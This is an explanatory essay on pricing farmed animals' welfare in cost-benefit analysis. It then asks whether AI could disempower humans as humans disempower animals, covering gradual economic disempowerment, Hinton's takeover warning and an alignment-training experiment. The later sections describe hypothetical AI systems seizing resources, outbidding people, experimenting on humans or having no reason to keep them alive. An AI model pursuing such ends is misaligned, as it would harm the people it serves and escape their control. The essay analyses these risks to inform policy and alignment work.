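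Few people defend this omission when asked directly. In a Swedish survey that Olof Johansson-Stenman published in 2018, over 95% of respondents agreed that public decisions should take animal suffering into account even when no human suffers from knowing about it. Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, so the result doesn't show how much weight they would give the animals. The economists Jim Leitzel and Sabina Shaikh have proposed giving animals either "partial standing" or "full standing" in cost-benefit analysis, but did not calculate any values.

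### A worked example for laying hens

Economists who calculate the value of animals' losses borrow a unit from health economics, the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. One QALY is a year in full health. If people would give up three months of life to avoid a year with a broken leg, that year counts as 0.75 QALYs. Hens can't answer such questions, so researchers score their lives using their housing, their health or the time they spend in pain.

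The next step is to convert the hen's score into human terms using a **welfare range**, an estimate of how intense a species' best and worst experiences can be relative to a human's. If a hen's range is 0.1, her worst suffering is a tenth as intense as a person's worst, assuming that each species' worst experiences are as intense as its best.

In the example below, 1,000 hens move from battery cages to an aviary. The change in welfare comes from an illustration in which Rethink Priorities supposes that a caged hen is half as badly off as a hen can be, and a cage-free hen a quarter as badly off. The welfare range is the group's median estimate for chickens, and the value of a human year is a round number.

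| Step | Input | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hens | 1,000 | 1,000 hens |
| Change in welfare, as a share of the worst a hen can feel | 0.25 | 250 |
| Years in the housing | 1.2 | 300 hen-years |
| Welfare range | 0.332 | 99.6 human years |
| Value of a human year | $100,000 | $9.96 million |

At Matthews and Sumner's figure of an extra 24.3 cents per dozen eggs, keeping 1,000 hens in an aviary costs about $7,300 more over 1.2 years if each hen lays 300 eggs a year. The hens' gain is worth more than 1,300 times that amount. For one hen over one year, the gain is $8,300 and the extra cost is about $6.

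The number of hens and the length of time do not affect this comparison, because the cost is proportional to both. The next table varies the other inputs one at a time.

| Input changed | Low value | Gain per hen-year | High value | Gain per hen-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in welfare | 0.05 | $1,660 | 1.0 | $33,200 |
| Welfare range | 0.002 | $50 | 0.869 | $21,700 |
| Value of a human year | $10,000 | $830 | $580,000 | $48,100 |

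The low and high welfare ranges are Rethink Priorities' 5th and 95th percentiles. They differ by a factor of more than 400, so the welfare range affects the estimate more than any other input. It does not change the conclusion, because even the lowest figure in the table is eight times the cost. The aviary fails the test only if several inputs are very low together. With all three at their low values, the gain is $1 per hen-year.

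A person who thinks animals matter less than people, even when they suffer equally, can discount the result further. That discount is a moral choice, whereas the welfare range is meant to describe what the hen can feel. In this example, the aviary would still be worth its cost if the hen's welfare were discounted by 99.9%.

The $100,000 in the last step of the calculation is what people would pay for a year of their own health, so the method values a hen's welfare as if she had a person's purchasing power. The result is meant for ranking policies, and nobody expects to collect the money. It would be higher in a rich country than in a poor one for identical hens.

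Boyle suggests a more cautious measure that avoids the conversion. He prices an animal's loss at the cost of the improvements that would leave it indifferent between being farmed and never existing. If life in an aviary is slightly better for a hen than never existing, a caged hen's loss is at most about $6 a year. This figure is the cost of repairing the harm and is a poor guide to its size. If farmers had to pay it, cages would still lose their cost advantage.

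### Where the welfare ranges come from

Nobody can measure the intensity of a hen's pain directly, so Rethink Priorities looked for indirect evidence. Its researchers began with theories about what pleasure and pain do for an animal, such as helping it learn, choose between options or notice what matters. They listed over 100 traits that, under those theories, might accompany more intense feelings, and searched the scientific literature for evidence of them in 11 farmed species.

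They combined the results in several statistical models and made two adjustments. The first allows for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than people do, and is based partly on how fast a light must flicker before the animal sees it as steady. The second lowers the estimate according to the chance that the species feels nothing.

| Species | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
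|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimps | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

The median for chickens compares how intensely a chicken and a person can feel at a given moment. It does not mean that three chickens are worth one person, because a person also lives far longer.

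The estimates assume that welfare consists entirely of pleasant and unpleasant experiences. If friendship, knowledge or achievement also makes a life go better, people may have more to gain and lose than the ranges imply. Rethink Priorities argues that dropping the assumption would lower the animals' figures by at most about two-thirds, because pain matters on nearly every theory of welfare. A two-thirds reduction would lower the gain in the hen example from $8,300 to about $2,800.

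A more troubling criticism is that the evidence on traits may overstate animals' abilities, because scientists tend to publish when they find an ability. *The Welfare Range Table*, which presents Rethink Priorities' literature review, notes that researchers rarely have evidence that an animal lacks a trait, and that many of the least-known traits are emotional. Rethink Priorities accepts the objection, but it counted missing evidence against the animals, which creates a bias in the opposite direction. It also scored most traits as simply present or absent, so a hen that cares for her chicks can get the same mark for parental care as a human parent.

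Bees score higher than salmon. Rethink Priorities finds this implausible but kept the result because it had no principled way to correct it. That is more honest than adjusting the figures until they look right, but it also means that small differences between species are not very reliable.

The choice of method affects the result far more than these details do. A simpler method compares the number of neurons in the forebrain, about 61 million in a chicken and 21 billion in a person. This gives a welfare range of 0.0029, less than a hundredth of Rethink Priorities' median. The hen's gain falls to about $73 a year, or $420 if a human year is worth $580,000, and the aviary still passes easily. For shrimps, the ratio of neurons is about one in a million, which is about 1/30,000 of the median in the table. But abilities do not rise in proportion to neuron counts, and no one has shown that the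 intensity of pain does.

Rethink Priorities calls its figures placeholders. They are useful for checking whether a decision depends on the welfare range, and the decision about aviaries does not. But any total that includes shrimps depends mostly on a guess about shrimps.

### Pricing a year of meat

Kuruc and McFadden (2023), in *Monetizing the externalities of animal agriculture*, estimated the harm from an entire diet. They added livestock to a standard economic model of climate change and counted the welfare of people and farmed animals together. They guessed which human life would be as bad as a farmed animal's, rather than using welfare ranges.

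Their model measures human welfare by income, with each extra dollar adding less welfare the richer a person is. It treats a life on $1.90 a day, then the international poverty line, as neither better nor worse than not existing. They assign every farmed animal the welfare of a person on $1 a day, a choice they admit is arbitrary. In the model, each year of such a life lowers total welfare by about 0.8 units. Offsetting that would take roughly $30,000 of extra income, shared among everyone in the world.

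| | Total harm | Of which environmental |
|---|---|---|
| One American's meat for a year | $122,837 | $47.45 |
| 20 g of protein from chicken | $325.35 | $0.01 |
| 20 g of protein from beef | $56.31 | $0.17 |
| 20 g of protein from pork | $32.79 | $0.03 |

Chicken is the most harmful because a serving takes about six times as much animal life as a serving of beef. Beef would be more harmful than chicken only if the harm to animals were about 1% of the estimate and a tonne of carbon dioxide did about $1,000 of damage, compared with $30 to $60 in the official estimates cited. The comparison assumes that a year of life is equally bad for a steer and a broiler. Most researchers think beef cattle live better than broilers, so correcting that assumption would strengthen the case against chicken.

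The figure of $122,837 needs more caution. By the model's formula, an average human year is worth about 1.9 units, so a farmed animal's year is over 40% as bad as an average person's is good. That is a strong claim about a chicken, and it follows from the choice of $1 a day. The figure also applies to only one person's diet at a time. Multiplied by about 340 million Americans, it comes to about $42 trillion a year, more than the American economy produces. An extra dollar would be worth much more to people who had given up that much income, so the total has no sensible meaning.

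Kuruc and McFadden therefore used the model separately to estimate how much meat the world should produce once people's enjoyment of it also counts, and found that the best amount was 45% less than now. If the animals' lives were only slightly worse than not existing, equal to a human life on $1.80 a day, the best cut was still about 10%. Their formula makes the last remaining portions of meat extremely valuable to people, so the best cut could never be 100%. The finding that production should fall is more informative than the 45% figure.

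Kuruc told Sentient Media that he does not literally believe the numbers. He hoped that publishing a wrong answer would provoke others into finding the mistakes.

### Whether the animals' lives are worth living

All of Kuruc and McFadden's results depend on the assumption that farmed animals would be better off not existing. If broilers instead have **lives worth living**, with more good than bad for the birds themselves, then eating less chicken counts as a loss in the same model, because fewer broilers get to live.

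Kuruc and McFadden give several reasons for thinking that farmed animals' lives are bad. People put down sick pets for the pets' own sake, and a typical farmed animal is probably worse off than many of those pets. Kuruc and McFadden also expect that a year as a person living on $1.90 a day would bring more happiness and less stress, boredom and pain than a year as an animal on a factory farm, though they call the comparison very imperfect. In a survey by Romain Espinosa and Nicolas Treich, large majorities of students, philosophers, activists and even farmers judged that broiler chickens in intensive sheds do not have lives worth living.

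Kuruc and McFadden's remaining reason for thinking that broilers' lives are bad is weaker. If each life were slightly good, a world with enough broiler sheds and no people would contain more welfare than the present one, which they find absurd. But the same argument would imply that any creature with a mildly pleasant life, including a contented hen on pasture, has a bad one. The argument is an objection to adding up welfare across ever larger populations, so it isn't evidence about how good or bad broilers' lives are.

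Norwood came to a different conclusion about broilers. For *Compassion, by the Pound*, his 2011 book with Lusk, he scored the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10, where a score below zero means a life not worth living. Knutsson (2013) reproduced the scores and asked Norwood how he chose them.

| Product | Animals that supply it | Their breeding animals |
|---|---|---|
| Beef | 6 | 8 |
| Milk | 4 | – |
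| Chicken meat | 3 | −4 |
| Cage-free eggs | 2 | 3 |
| Pork | −2 | −7 |
| Eggs from caged hens | −8 | 3 |
| Veal | −8 | – |

Norwood described the scores as "little more than judgment calls". He considered how an animal feels over its whole life, so slaughter hardly affected the scores. Parents of broilers scored low because farmers keep them hungry to limit their growth. He marked cage-free hens down for their higher death rate but still put them ten points above caged hens. That gap is much bigger than the improvement in the worked example and accounts for the high value of 1.0.

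In *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound*, Tomasik (2009) considers Norwood's assessments far too optimistic. The score for broilers does look high given the British survey in which more than a quarter of the birds walked badly enough to be in pain. But no measurement establishes the zero point, and counting hours of pain cannot settle the matter unless pleasant hours are counted just as carefully.

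The estimate depends heavily on whether an animal's welfare is positive or negative. With the same welfare range and value of a human year as in the hen example, a broiler that lives six weeks at 3 out of 10 has a life worth about $1,150. At −3, the same life is a loss of about $1,150. An economist who judged the two equally likely would value a change in the number of broilers at zero, and a small shift in her opinion would make that value positive or negative.

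The Victorian writer Leslie Stephen wrote that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon." *Taking Life* (2011) calls this the replaceability argument, because it treats the life of the next pig as compensation for the death of the last one. If Norwood's score of −2 is right, the argument fails for ordinary pork, because the demand for bacon gives those pigs lives they would be better off without. It might hold for pigs kept with pasture and shelter, which Norwood scored at 4.

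Even then, many people doubt that creating a good life makes up for ending another. *Consequentialism and Nonhuman Animals* (2020) describes the worry that judging actions only by their results could require people to farm more animals whenever the animals' lives are good. In *Valuing humane lives in two-level utilitarianism*, Delon argues that a version of the replaceability argument that combines humane farming with respect for the animals fails on its own terms and instead supports alternatives to animal farming.

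Economists can also set a higher bar. Blackorby and Donaldson (1992), in *Pigs and Guinea Pigs*, take both the animals' suffering and the numbers brought into existence into account. In critical-level utilitarianism, the approach they helped to develop, an extra life improves the total only if its welfare exceeds a chosen level:

Value of an extra life = years lived × (yearly welfare − critical level)

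A hen with a welfare of 1 has a life that is worth living for her. If the critical level is 2, adding her life lowers the total by 1 for each year she lives. If the critical level is 0, adding her life raises the total by 1 for each year. The level is an ethical choice, so better data on hens could not determine it.

*Pigs and Guinea Pigs* concludes that even where using animals is morally acceptable, unregulated markets produce too many food animals. It also finds that farm animals need "bills of rights", meaning minimum standards of treatment that markets would not provide. A tax on using animals would not replace these standards, and Boyle notes that the government has no obvious way to pass the revenue on to the animals.

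The sign problem matters much less for housing. If 1,000 hens move from cages to an aviary, the gain is the difference between their lives before and after, wherever the zero point is. Higher egg prices might reduce the flock to 980, but that would change the gain far too little to reverse the result. In the worked example, the yearly gain would be 255 units instead of 250, because 20 fewer hens would live bad lives. With Norwood's scores, where aviary hens have good lives, it would be 996 instead of 1,000.

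Slower-growing broilers are harder to assess because they live longer. If an ordinary broiler lives 35 days at 50% of the worst possible suffering, it suffers the equivalent of 17.5 days at the worst. A slower-growing bird that lives 56 days at 35% suffers the equivalent of 19.6 days, which is more in total even though each day is better. The example shows only that an improvement per day is not enough to make the whole life better. The estimates of time in pain for the European Chicken Commitment cover the whole life and still show less severe pain, which suggests that real slower-growing birds do better than the one in this example.

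### Whether uncertain figures are better than none

One objection is that such guesses have no place in government decisions. A figure of $8,300 looks precise, and officials could forget that it rests on an invented score and a disputed welfare range. An interested party could also choose the inputs to get the answer it wanted. Innocent mistakes are possible too, and Rethink Priorities' own explanation contains one. In one example, Rethink Priorities assumes that hens' worst experiences are nine times as intense as their best, and that people's lives never fall below neutral. It says these assumptions would change the value of a year in an aviary from 0.025 human years to 0.225. Its own figures give 0.0225, so the value barely changes.

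Defenders reply that leaving hens out values their losses at zero, which is also a guess. *Animals in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, an American law review article, argues that government agencies usually may count animals' welfare, and often must if a policy would affect them substantially. *Existence Value*, a set of slides by Kuruc, gives a practical reason for valuing it. Kuruc would gladly cut the number of factory-farmed animals by 10% if it cost nothing, but economists can give him very little help in choosing between that cut and a given reduction in poverty.

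The reply is convincing for cages. An official who saw a 99% chance that the hens' gain was worth nothing and a 1% chance that it was worth $8,300 would still expect a gain of $83 per hen for a cost of $6, so zero would be a much worse guess than $83. The reply is weaker for the number of broilers, because using a figure with the wrong sign can do more harm than using no figure. If the official thought it 60% likely that a broiler's life was worth −$1,150 and 40% likely that it was worth $1,150, preventing one such life would bring an expected gain of $230, but with the odds reversed it would bring an expected loss of $230.

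Officials can often avoid choosing a single figure by working out what would have to be true for a policy to pass. Suppose a medical experiment would harm 20 chimpanzees, a total loss equal to 136 human QALYs, and has a 10% chance of producing a drug. If the drug cured a third of the patients who took it and gave each of those cured three more years of full health, the expected benefit would be 0.1 QALYs per patient. Over all future years, at a 5% discount rate, that adds up to 2 QALYs for each patient treated per year, so the experiment passes only if more than 68 people would take the drug each year. An aviary rule passes if a hen's welfare range exceeds about 0.00024, or one four-thousandth, of a person's. A minister who rejects the rule on cost grounds would have to believe that the true figure is lower, that hens should count for almost nothing, or that aviaries barely improve their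 lives.

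## Would humans without income fare like farmed animals in an AI-run economy?

Economists have to estimate what a hen's welfare is worth because she has no money to spend on it. Most adults do have money, and most of them get it by working. If artificial intelligence (AI) did that work more cheaply, people with no other income might end up in the hen's position, with wishes that no longer affect what the economy produces. The argument has five steps:

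1. AI does nearly all work better or more cheaply than people, so employers stop hiring them.
2. Wages disappear, and people spend less.
3. Producers turn to whoever still has money.
4. People without money come to depend on others' concern and on law.
5. Concern and law protect them about as badly as they protect farmed animals.

The first three steps and much of the fourth come from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), whose title refers to the hypothesis that humans gradually lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. The paper mentions farmed animals only once, when it compares people in such an economy to "cattle in an industrial farm", fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. It doesn't discuss the animals' lack of purchasing power or predict that anyone would raise people for their bodies. The fifth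 step, which is the weakest, therefore goes beyond the paper.

### From lost wages to lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy serves people mainly because they have money, and that they have money mainly because they can do useful work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. AI might be able to do those too.

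Competition would speed up the change. A person needs years of training, while a company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of computing. A firm that insists on human supervision may lose business to one that doesn't, just as a farmer who refuses to use cages loses business to one who uses them. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes it more likely that AI will take them.

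The paper describes two outcomes. In **relative disempowerment**, people stay well off but control a shrinking share of the economy. In **absolute disempowerment**, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. The first could turn into the second. Suppose a household earns $50,000 and spends $10,000 of it on food, heating and housing. The economy grows a hundredfold, and the household's income rises fivefold to $250,000. It is much richer, but its share of the economy has fallen by 95%. AI companies then bid up the price of the land and energy needed for food, heating and housing, and the household's basic needs rise thirtyfold in cost to $300,000. It can no longer afford them, even if films and legal advice have become much cheaper.

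### Whether work will disappear

The employment evidence available in 2026 does not show a general collapse in demand for workers. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *You are not a horse* (2026), finds that AI has sped up many tasks but is only starting to replace people in some of them. In one large customer-support operation, for example, workers with AI resolved about 15% more problems per hour. In the American industries that use the most software, workers receive 67% of the value added, compared with 55% in those that use the least. Edwards (2026), in *‘Humans could go the way of horses’*, reports that Goldman Sachs's estimate of future job losses pleasantly surprised the bank's analysts. But that estimate does not measure actual losses, and national averages can hide losses among particular groups, such as young people looking for a first job.

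Steady employment is only weak evidence against the argument. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse shortly before AI can do everything. If that model is right, early data would look reassuring even though wages were going to collapse later.

Albrecht's better argument is that labour's share of spending would fall to zero only if human work vanished from everything people buy. Suppose AI does all the work in 85% of the economy. The other 15% of spending goes to things like elder care, live music and skilled trades, and at least 30% of that money pays for human work. Labour's share of all spending is then at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%. If it fell from 60% to 4.5%, the economy would have to grow about thirteenfold to keep workers' total pay the same.

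The 4.5% follows from the numbers Albrecht assumed, so it isn't a lower limit on labour's share. He expects richer people to keep paying for things made by humans. In one experiment, making an artwork exclusive raised its value by 44% if a person had made it and by 21% if AI had. He also reports a counterargument from the economist Philip Trammell, that AI could reduce human services' share of the market by offering ever more alternatives. Trammell compares them to original Coca-Cola, whose share of the American soda market fell from half to less than a fifth because companies kept inventing other drinks. Albrecht's evidence also concerns what human buyers want, so we can learn little from it about an economy in which people do only a small part of the buying.

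The third step holds even if AI systems don't own money. If AI companies belong to a few shareholders, the economy will produce what those shareholders buy and the chips and electricity the companies need. A person with neither a job nor shares has the same problem whether the money belongs to AI systems or to shareholders.

### Property

If work did disappear, people would still have property, votes, legal rights and the ability to organise, none of which farmed animals have ever had.

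Property alone could protect humans from the fate of farmed animals. In *Prefer Law To Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compares people in a world of far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly want neighbours who respect their savings. Hanson argues that if robots settle their own disputes under the same law, people could live comfortably on what they own. They wouldn't need to own a large share, because if the world economy grew a hundredfold, 1% of it would equal everything the world produces today.

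However, a law can protect one group's property while denying property rights to another group. Slaveholders' courts enforced contracts and property rights among slaveholders, including the right to own people. Hanson's argument works only if robots would lose by making a similar exception for humans.

Property also protects only those who have some. The poorer half of American households own about 1% of the country's company shares. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell discusses the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that rich people's wealth tends to grow faster than poor people's, mainly because they earn higher returns and partly because they save more. If wages vanished, most people would have to live on government payments or the generosity of the rich.

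Even large owners of capital might end up with a smaller share of wealth. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge notes that landowning aristocrats held most of the wealth and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution, but most of the new wealth went to people who built factories and railways. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital that today's investors will find hard to recognise or buy into. Investors would also struggle to supervise companies run by AI systems that know far more than they do.

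In Millidge's argument, owners eventually lose most of the economy even if only a small part of their share passes to newcomers in each round of growth. Owners who start with the whole economy have half of it after 69 rounds if they lose 1% of their share each round, and less than 1% after seven rounds if they lose half. But they can still get richer, by almost 9% a round if the economy grows by 10% and they lose 1% of their share. Millidge accepts that people would probably live much better than they do now, so his argument mainly supports the claim that they would be disempowered in relative terms.

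The comparison with aristocrats is also incomplete because the industrialists who overtook them were people, who could legally own factories. AI systems can't legally own anything, so wealth that today's owners lose goes to other humans unless the law changes or owners let AI run their assets with little supervision. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects many people to give AI this control because an AI that waits for human approval would be slower than its rivals. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical future in which the law makes robots legal persons, who earn wages and eventually outnumber humans as consumers and voters.

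In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) defend markets and democracy by pointing to Marx's failed prediction that industrial capitalism would drive down wages and concentrate wealth until it ended in crisis. Instead, wages rose, voters created welfare states, and the American government broke up Standard Oil. Goldstein and Salib also argue that trade moves resources to whoever values them most, regardless of who owned them first.

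Their evidence is reassuring about monopolies but less so about people who can't work. Wages rose after Marx while employers still needed workers, and the first step removes that need. If trade moves resources away from their first owners, it could also move them away from humans. Humans would be paid for what they sold, but they would have to make that money last.

### Votes and the power to refuse

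*How to Count AIs* (2026) responds to the disempowerment argument by saying that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They could vote to tax AI companies and share out the money. Wassily Leontief, the economist who popularized the comparison between workers and horses, remarked that horses might have got money from Congress if they could have voted.

Kulveit and colleagues respond that elections are only part of the reason governments serve their citizens. Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers. A general who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, but he might not have that worry with machines. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government could neglect everyone else without losing much revenue. Taxing AI to support people therefore gives them an income but makes them more dependent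 on the state.

Countries that live on oil money offer a partial test, because their governments depend less on their citizens' work and taxes, though they still need soldiers and officials. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments don't need their labour. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries where oil has paid for public jobs and subsidies, although their citizens have little say in government. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil. These cases suggest that a government that doesn't need its people's taxes may deny them power without leaving them destitute.

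Farmed animals are a counterexample to a claim that David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, made to the interviewer Rob Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." An egg company needs its hens, but they gain very little from this because they can't withhold eggs to get more room. People benefited from being needed because they could quit, strike or refuse to fight. AI would weaken that power by giving employers and governments a substitute for them.

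Duvenaud also thinks that if 30% or 40% of people had no job and plenty of time to demand a larger share, governments would restrict their freedom to do so. Wiblin pointed out a tension in this, because people with more time and their own AI assistants might be unusually effective activists. Governments would then be restricting them because they were, at least for a while, powerful.

Unlike animals, people can also see the danger coming and pass laws while employers and governments still need them. *Position* recommends taxing AI early for this reason. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes handing over decisions from losing the ability to take them back. People delegate all the time, to pilots and pension funds for example, and disempowerment becomes permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain control. Early laws are most useful if they protect that ability,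 but they need governments to cooperate. A country that restricted AI on its own could fall behind its rivals, as British pig farmers did when Britain banned sow stalls before its neighbours.

### Chicken, horse or wild animal

Even if every protection failed, people might not be treated like farmed chickens. Humans have harmed other animals for different reasons, and what happened to the animals has depended on what the humans wanted.

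| Animal | What humans want | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | its body and eggs | farmers breed billions and confine them |
| Working horse | its labour | owners keep fewer once machines are cheaper |
| Wild animal | the land it lives on | it loses its habitat and its numbers fall |

Farmers confine chickens to get cheap meat and eggs, so a factory farm for people would need a similarly valuable product. Human labour can't be that product, because the premise is that AI does the work more cheaply. Machines don't eat meat, and keeping a person alive costs far more than raising a chicken.

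Some exceptions are possible. If the law required every company to have a human owner, AI-run companies might want compliant people to sign documents. Advertisers and political movements already compete for people's attention and votes, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could exploit people for such purposes much more effectively. Such uses would be closer to farming, since someone would profit from keeping people in a particular condition. But people whose signatures or votes were valuable would still have something to bargain with, as long as they were free to refuse.

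Horses are a closer analogy than farmed animals for humans who lose their wages. By Albrecht's figures, the number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920. Railways didn't replace horses at first, because goods still had to get to and from the station. Cars, lorries and tractors later did, and by 1960 only about 3 million farm horses and mules remained, a fall of 89%. The magazine Commonweal gives about 20 million in 1915 and 4.5 million in 1959, a fall of 78%. The two sets of figures probably differ in which animals they include.

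A horse could still pull a plough in 1950, but as Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* explains, its work was no longer worth its feed and care. The same could happen to a person. If AI can do a day's bookkeeping for $5, an equally good bookkeeper can't earn much more than that for the same work. As economists point out, people can usually find useful work even if machines are better at everything, but nothing guarantees that it will pay enough to live on.

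Comparing workers to horses has misled people before. *Learning more from horse employment history* notes that Leontief's warning that machines would displace workers as they had horses seemed to be coming true in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10%, but unemployment has generally stayed far below that since. People can learn new jobs far more easily than horses can. Horse numbers also fell because owners controlled breeding and could send unwanted animals to slaughter. Nobody breeds workers to meet demand, so a collapse in wages would first make people poorer rather than shrink the population. The United States still has several million horses, mostly because people enjoy riding, racing or owning them.

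Wild animals are the closest match for absolute disempowerment. When a company clears a forest for a plantation, it wants the land, and it usually has no use for the orangutans and no wish to hurt them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials.

Suppose a family grows $2,000 worth of food a year on an acre that an AI company would rent for $200,000. If the family owns the acre, it can stay, or leave and become rich from the rent. If it rents, the landlord can replace it with the company. If the government taxes land at a tenth of its rental value, even an owner who wants to stay owes $20,000 a year, ten times what the food is worth. An orangutan can't own the forest it lives in, so it would get none of the rent if a company took over the land.

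Duvenaud fears that ownership might stop protecting people at that stage. Governments or AI systems could come to see it as selfish for a few humans to occupy an acre whose energy could support millions of digital minds. He admits that he has no conclusive argument that people would lose everything, and in the shorter term he expects most goods and services to become cheaper and better.

Most of the economic argument therefore points to neglect or displacement rather than farming. Farming increases the number of animals it harms, while displacement reduces animal numbers. Livestock now weigh more than ten times as much as all wild mammals. The difference would matter little to a family that couldn't afford food, but it affects the remedy. A hen needs rules about how her owner treats her, while a displaced family mainly needs income and a secure right to its home.

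### Why people do not trade with ants

People who hope that powerful AI would trade with humans often hear the reply that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, thinks ants could do useful work for humans, such as cleaning pipes, repairing things in narrow gaps or keeping other insects off crops. She therefore rejects the usual explanation that humans don't trade with ants because ants have nothing to offer.

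She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and she allows $5 to make the job attractive. A large colony can strip about 70 g of meat from a carcass in a day, which is more than she would expect the crumbs on a small cafeteria's floor to weigh. Light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour. Both sides could gain from a deal, but nobody can tell the ants what the job is or that they would be paid for it.

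People and AI systems can communicate, so a human who lacked value to AI could still make an offer. The table separates the problem of lacking value from the problem of being unable to make an offer.

| | Can bargain | Cannot bargain |
|---|---|---|
| **Has something others want** | a worker with a scarce skill | a laying hen, an ant colony |
| **Has nothing others want** | a person with no property whose work AI does for less | an old carthorse |

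A laying hen would gain from a trustee who could sell some of her eggs, as in the earlier example, because she produces something valuable but cannot trade it herself. A better negotiator would achieve little for a person without income who can already trade but has nothing to sell.

Grace notes that AI could become very powerful long before people run out of useful things to do, so humans might keep some niche jobs for a while. Even someone with no useful skills can offer to move out of the way. Ants can't make that offer, so people often poison them, though a plate of honey in the garden would be cheaper if ants could agree to stay away in return.

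The value of such an offer depends on the law. If the family on the acre owns its land, it can ask for nearly $200,000 a year to leave. If the family has no legal right to stay, the company will pay no more than the cost of removing it by force.

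## Does the treatment of animals show how a more capable AI would treat humans?

A family with no legal right to its land depends on how the company that wants the land chooses to act. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has suggested that people could become similarly dependent on AI. In a profile in Time (2023), he predicts that AI will become smarter than people and take over, and tells anyone who wonders how that feels to "ask a chicken". He repeated the line in a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025).

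The argument behind the remark concerns how the powerful behave, so it would apply even without markets:

1. Humans are far more capable than chickens and decide how chickens live.
2. Most humans say they care about animals' suffering.
3. Humans nevertheless keep tens of billions of animals on factory farms.
4. A more capable being's concern is therefore poor protection.
5. AI may become far more capable than humans, so humans should not count on its concern.

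Good evidence supports the first three steps. In Johansson-Stenman's Swedish survey, for example, nearly all respondents wanted public decisions to take animal suffering into account. The fourth step is true as a warning but is little help in predicting how AI would treat humans, because humans treat some less capable animals very well. Hinton's interviewer, Steven Bartlett, responded with the example of his French bulldog, which has no idea where he goes each day. Pigs are probably about as intelligent as dogs, so intelligence can't explain why pigs are kept in crates and dogs in homes, and what people want from each animal explains more of the difference.

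Hinton often puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10–20%, and he calls this a gut feeling.

### What an AI would want from people

Chickens suffer on farms because people want their meat and eggs. Sparrows are no more able to resist people, but nobody farms them. An AI that didn't need human bodies or labour would have no similar reason to farm humans.

An AI might still want people for other purposes. Scientists experiment on roughly 100 to 200 million animals a year, often because animals' bodies work much like human ones. An AI that wanted to predict or persuade people might have a similar reason to experiment on them. It would need far fewer people than the food industry needs chickens. But if it could simulate people on computers, the number could be enormous. An AI might also need human workers for a while to run power stations and chip factories.

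Even an AI that had a use for something people supply might find a more efficient source. A broiler chicken uses part of its feed to grow feathers, bones and a brain, which few people want to buy. A person uses about 100 watts day and night but sleeps for a third of the time. Sufficiently advanced technology should be able to supply what the chicken or the person did without keeping a whole animal alive.

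Humans have sometimes replaced animals in this way. Diabetics used insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle until the 1980s, when companies began to make human insulin with bacteria. But substitutes don't always end exploitation, because technology can also make it cheaper. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps in the nineteenth century, yet whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century. Faster ships had made whales easier to catch, and factories had found new uses for the oil, such as margarine.

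The efficiency argument is probably right in the long run, but that can take many decades. Farmers have kept hens in cages for over seventy years, and no substitute has yet taken most of the market for eggs. An AI that invented things much faster than people would presumably develop substitutes sooner.

An AI with no use for people would also have no selfish reason to keep them alive. If it wanted their land, it would leave them some only if it cared about them.

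### Whether people can train an AI to care

People choose the data and goals they use to train AI, whereas chickens had no part in forming human values. This is the most important difference between the two cases, but it helps humans only if the training works. If developers can make an AI care about suffering, they can presumably make it care about humans, who suffer too.

Hinton thinks people won't be able to stop a smarter AI from getting rid of them if it wants to, so they must design it never to want to. His one example of a less intelligent being in control of a more intelligent one is a baby, whose mother can't bear to hear it cry. According to TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he considers such instincts essential for AI. But evolution took a long time to produce them, and Hinton admits that they don't work in every mother. He also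 compares today's AI to a tiger cub that will grow strong enough to kill its owner, and says it isn't clear that people can make AI safe.

A small experiment gives the design argument some support. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a language model on about 3,000 artificial documents that linked being a helpful AI with compassion for animals. They trained another copy on questions with compassionate answers. On a test of reasoning about animals, graded by a separate AI, the first copy scored 77% and the second 40%. The first was trained on about 27 times as much relevant text, so the comparison doesn't show that documents are a better format. The first copy also became more compassionate towards humans, although the documents were about animals.

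The advantage had disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary training on unrelated subjects. The model was also small, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so a large commercial model might behave differently.

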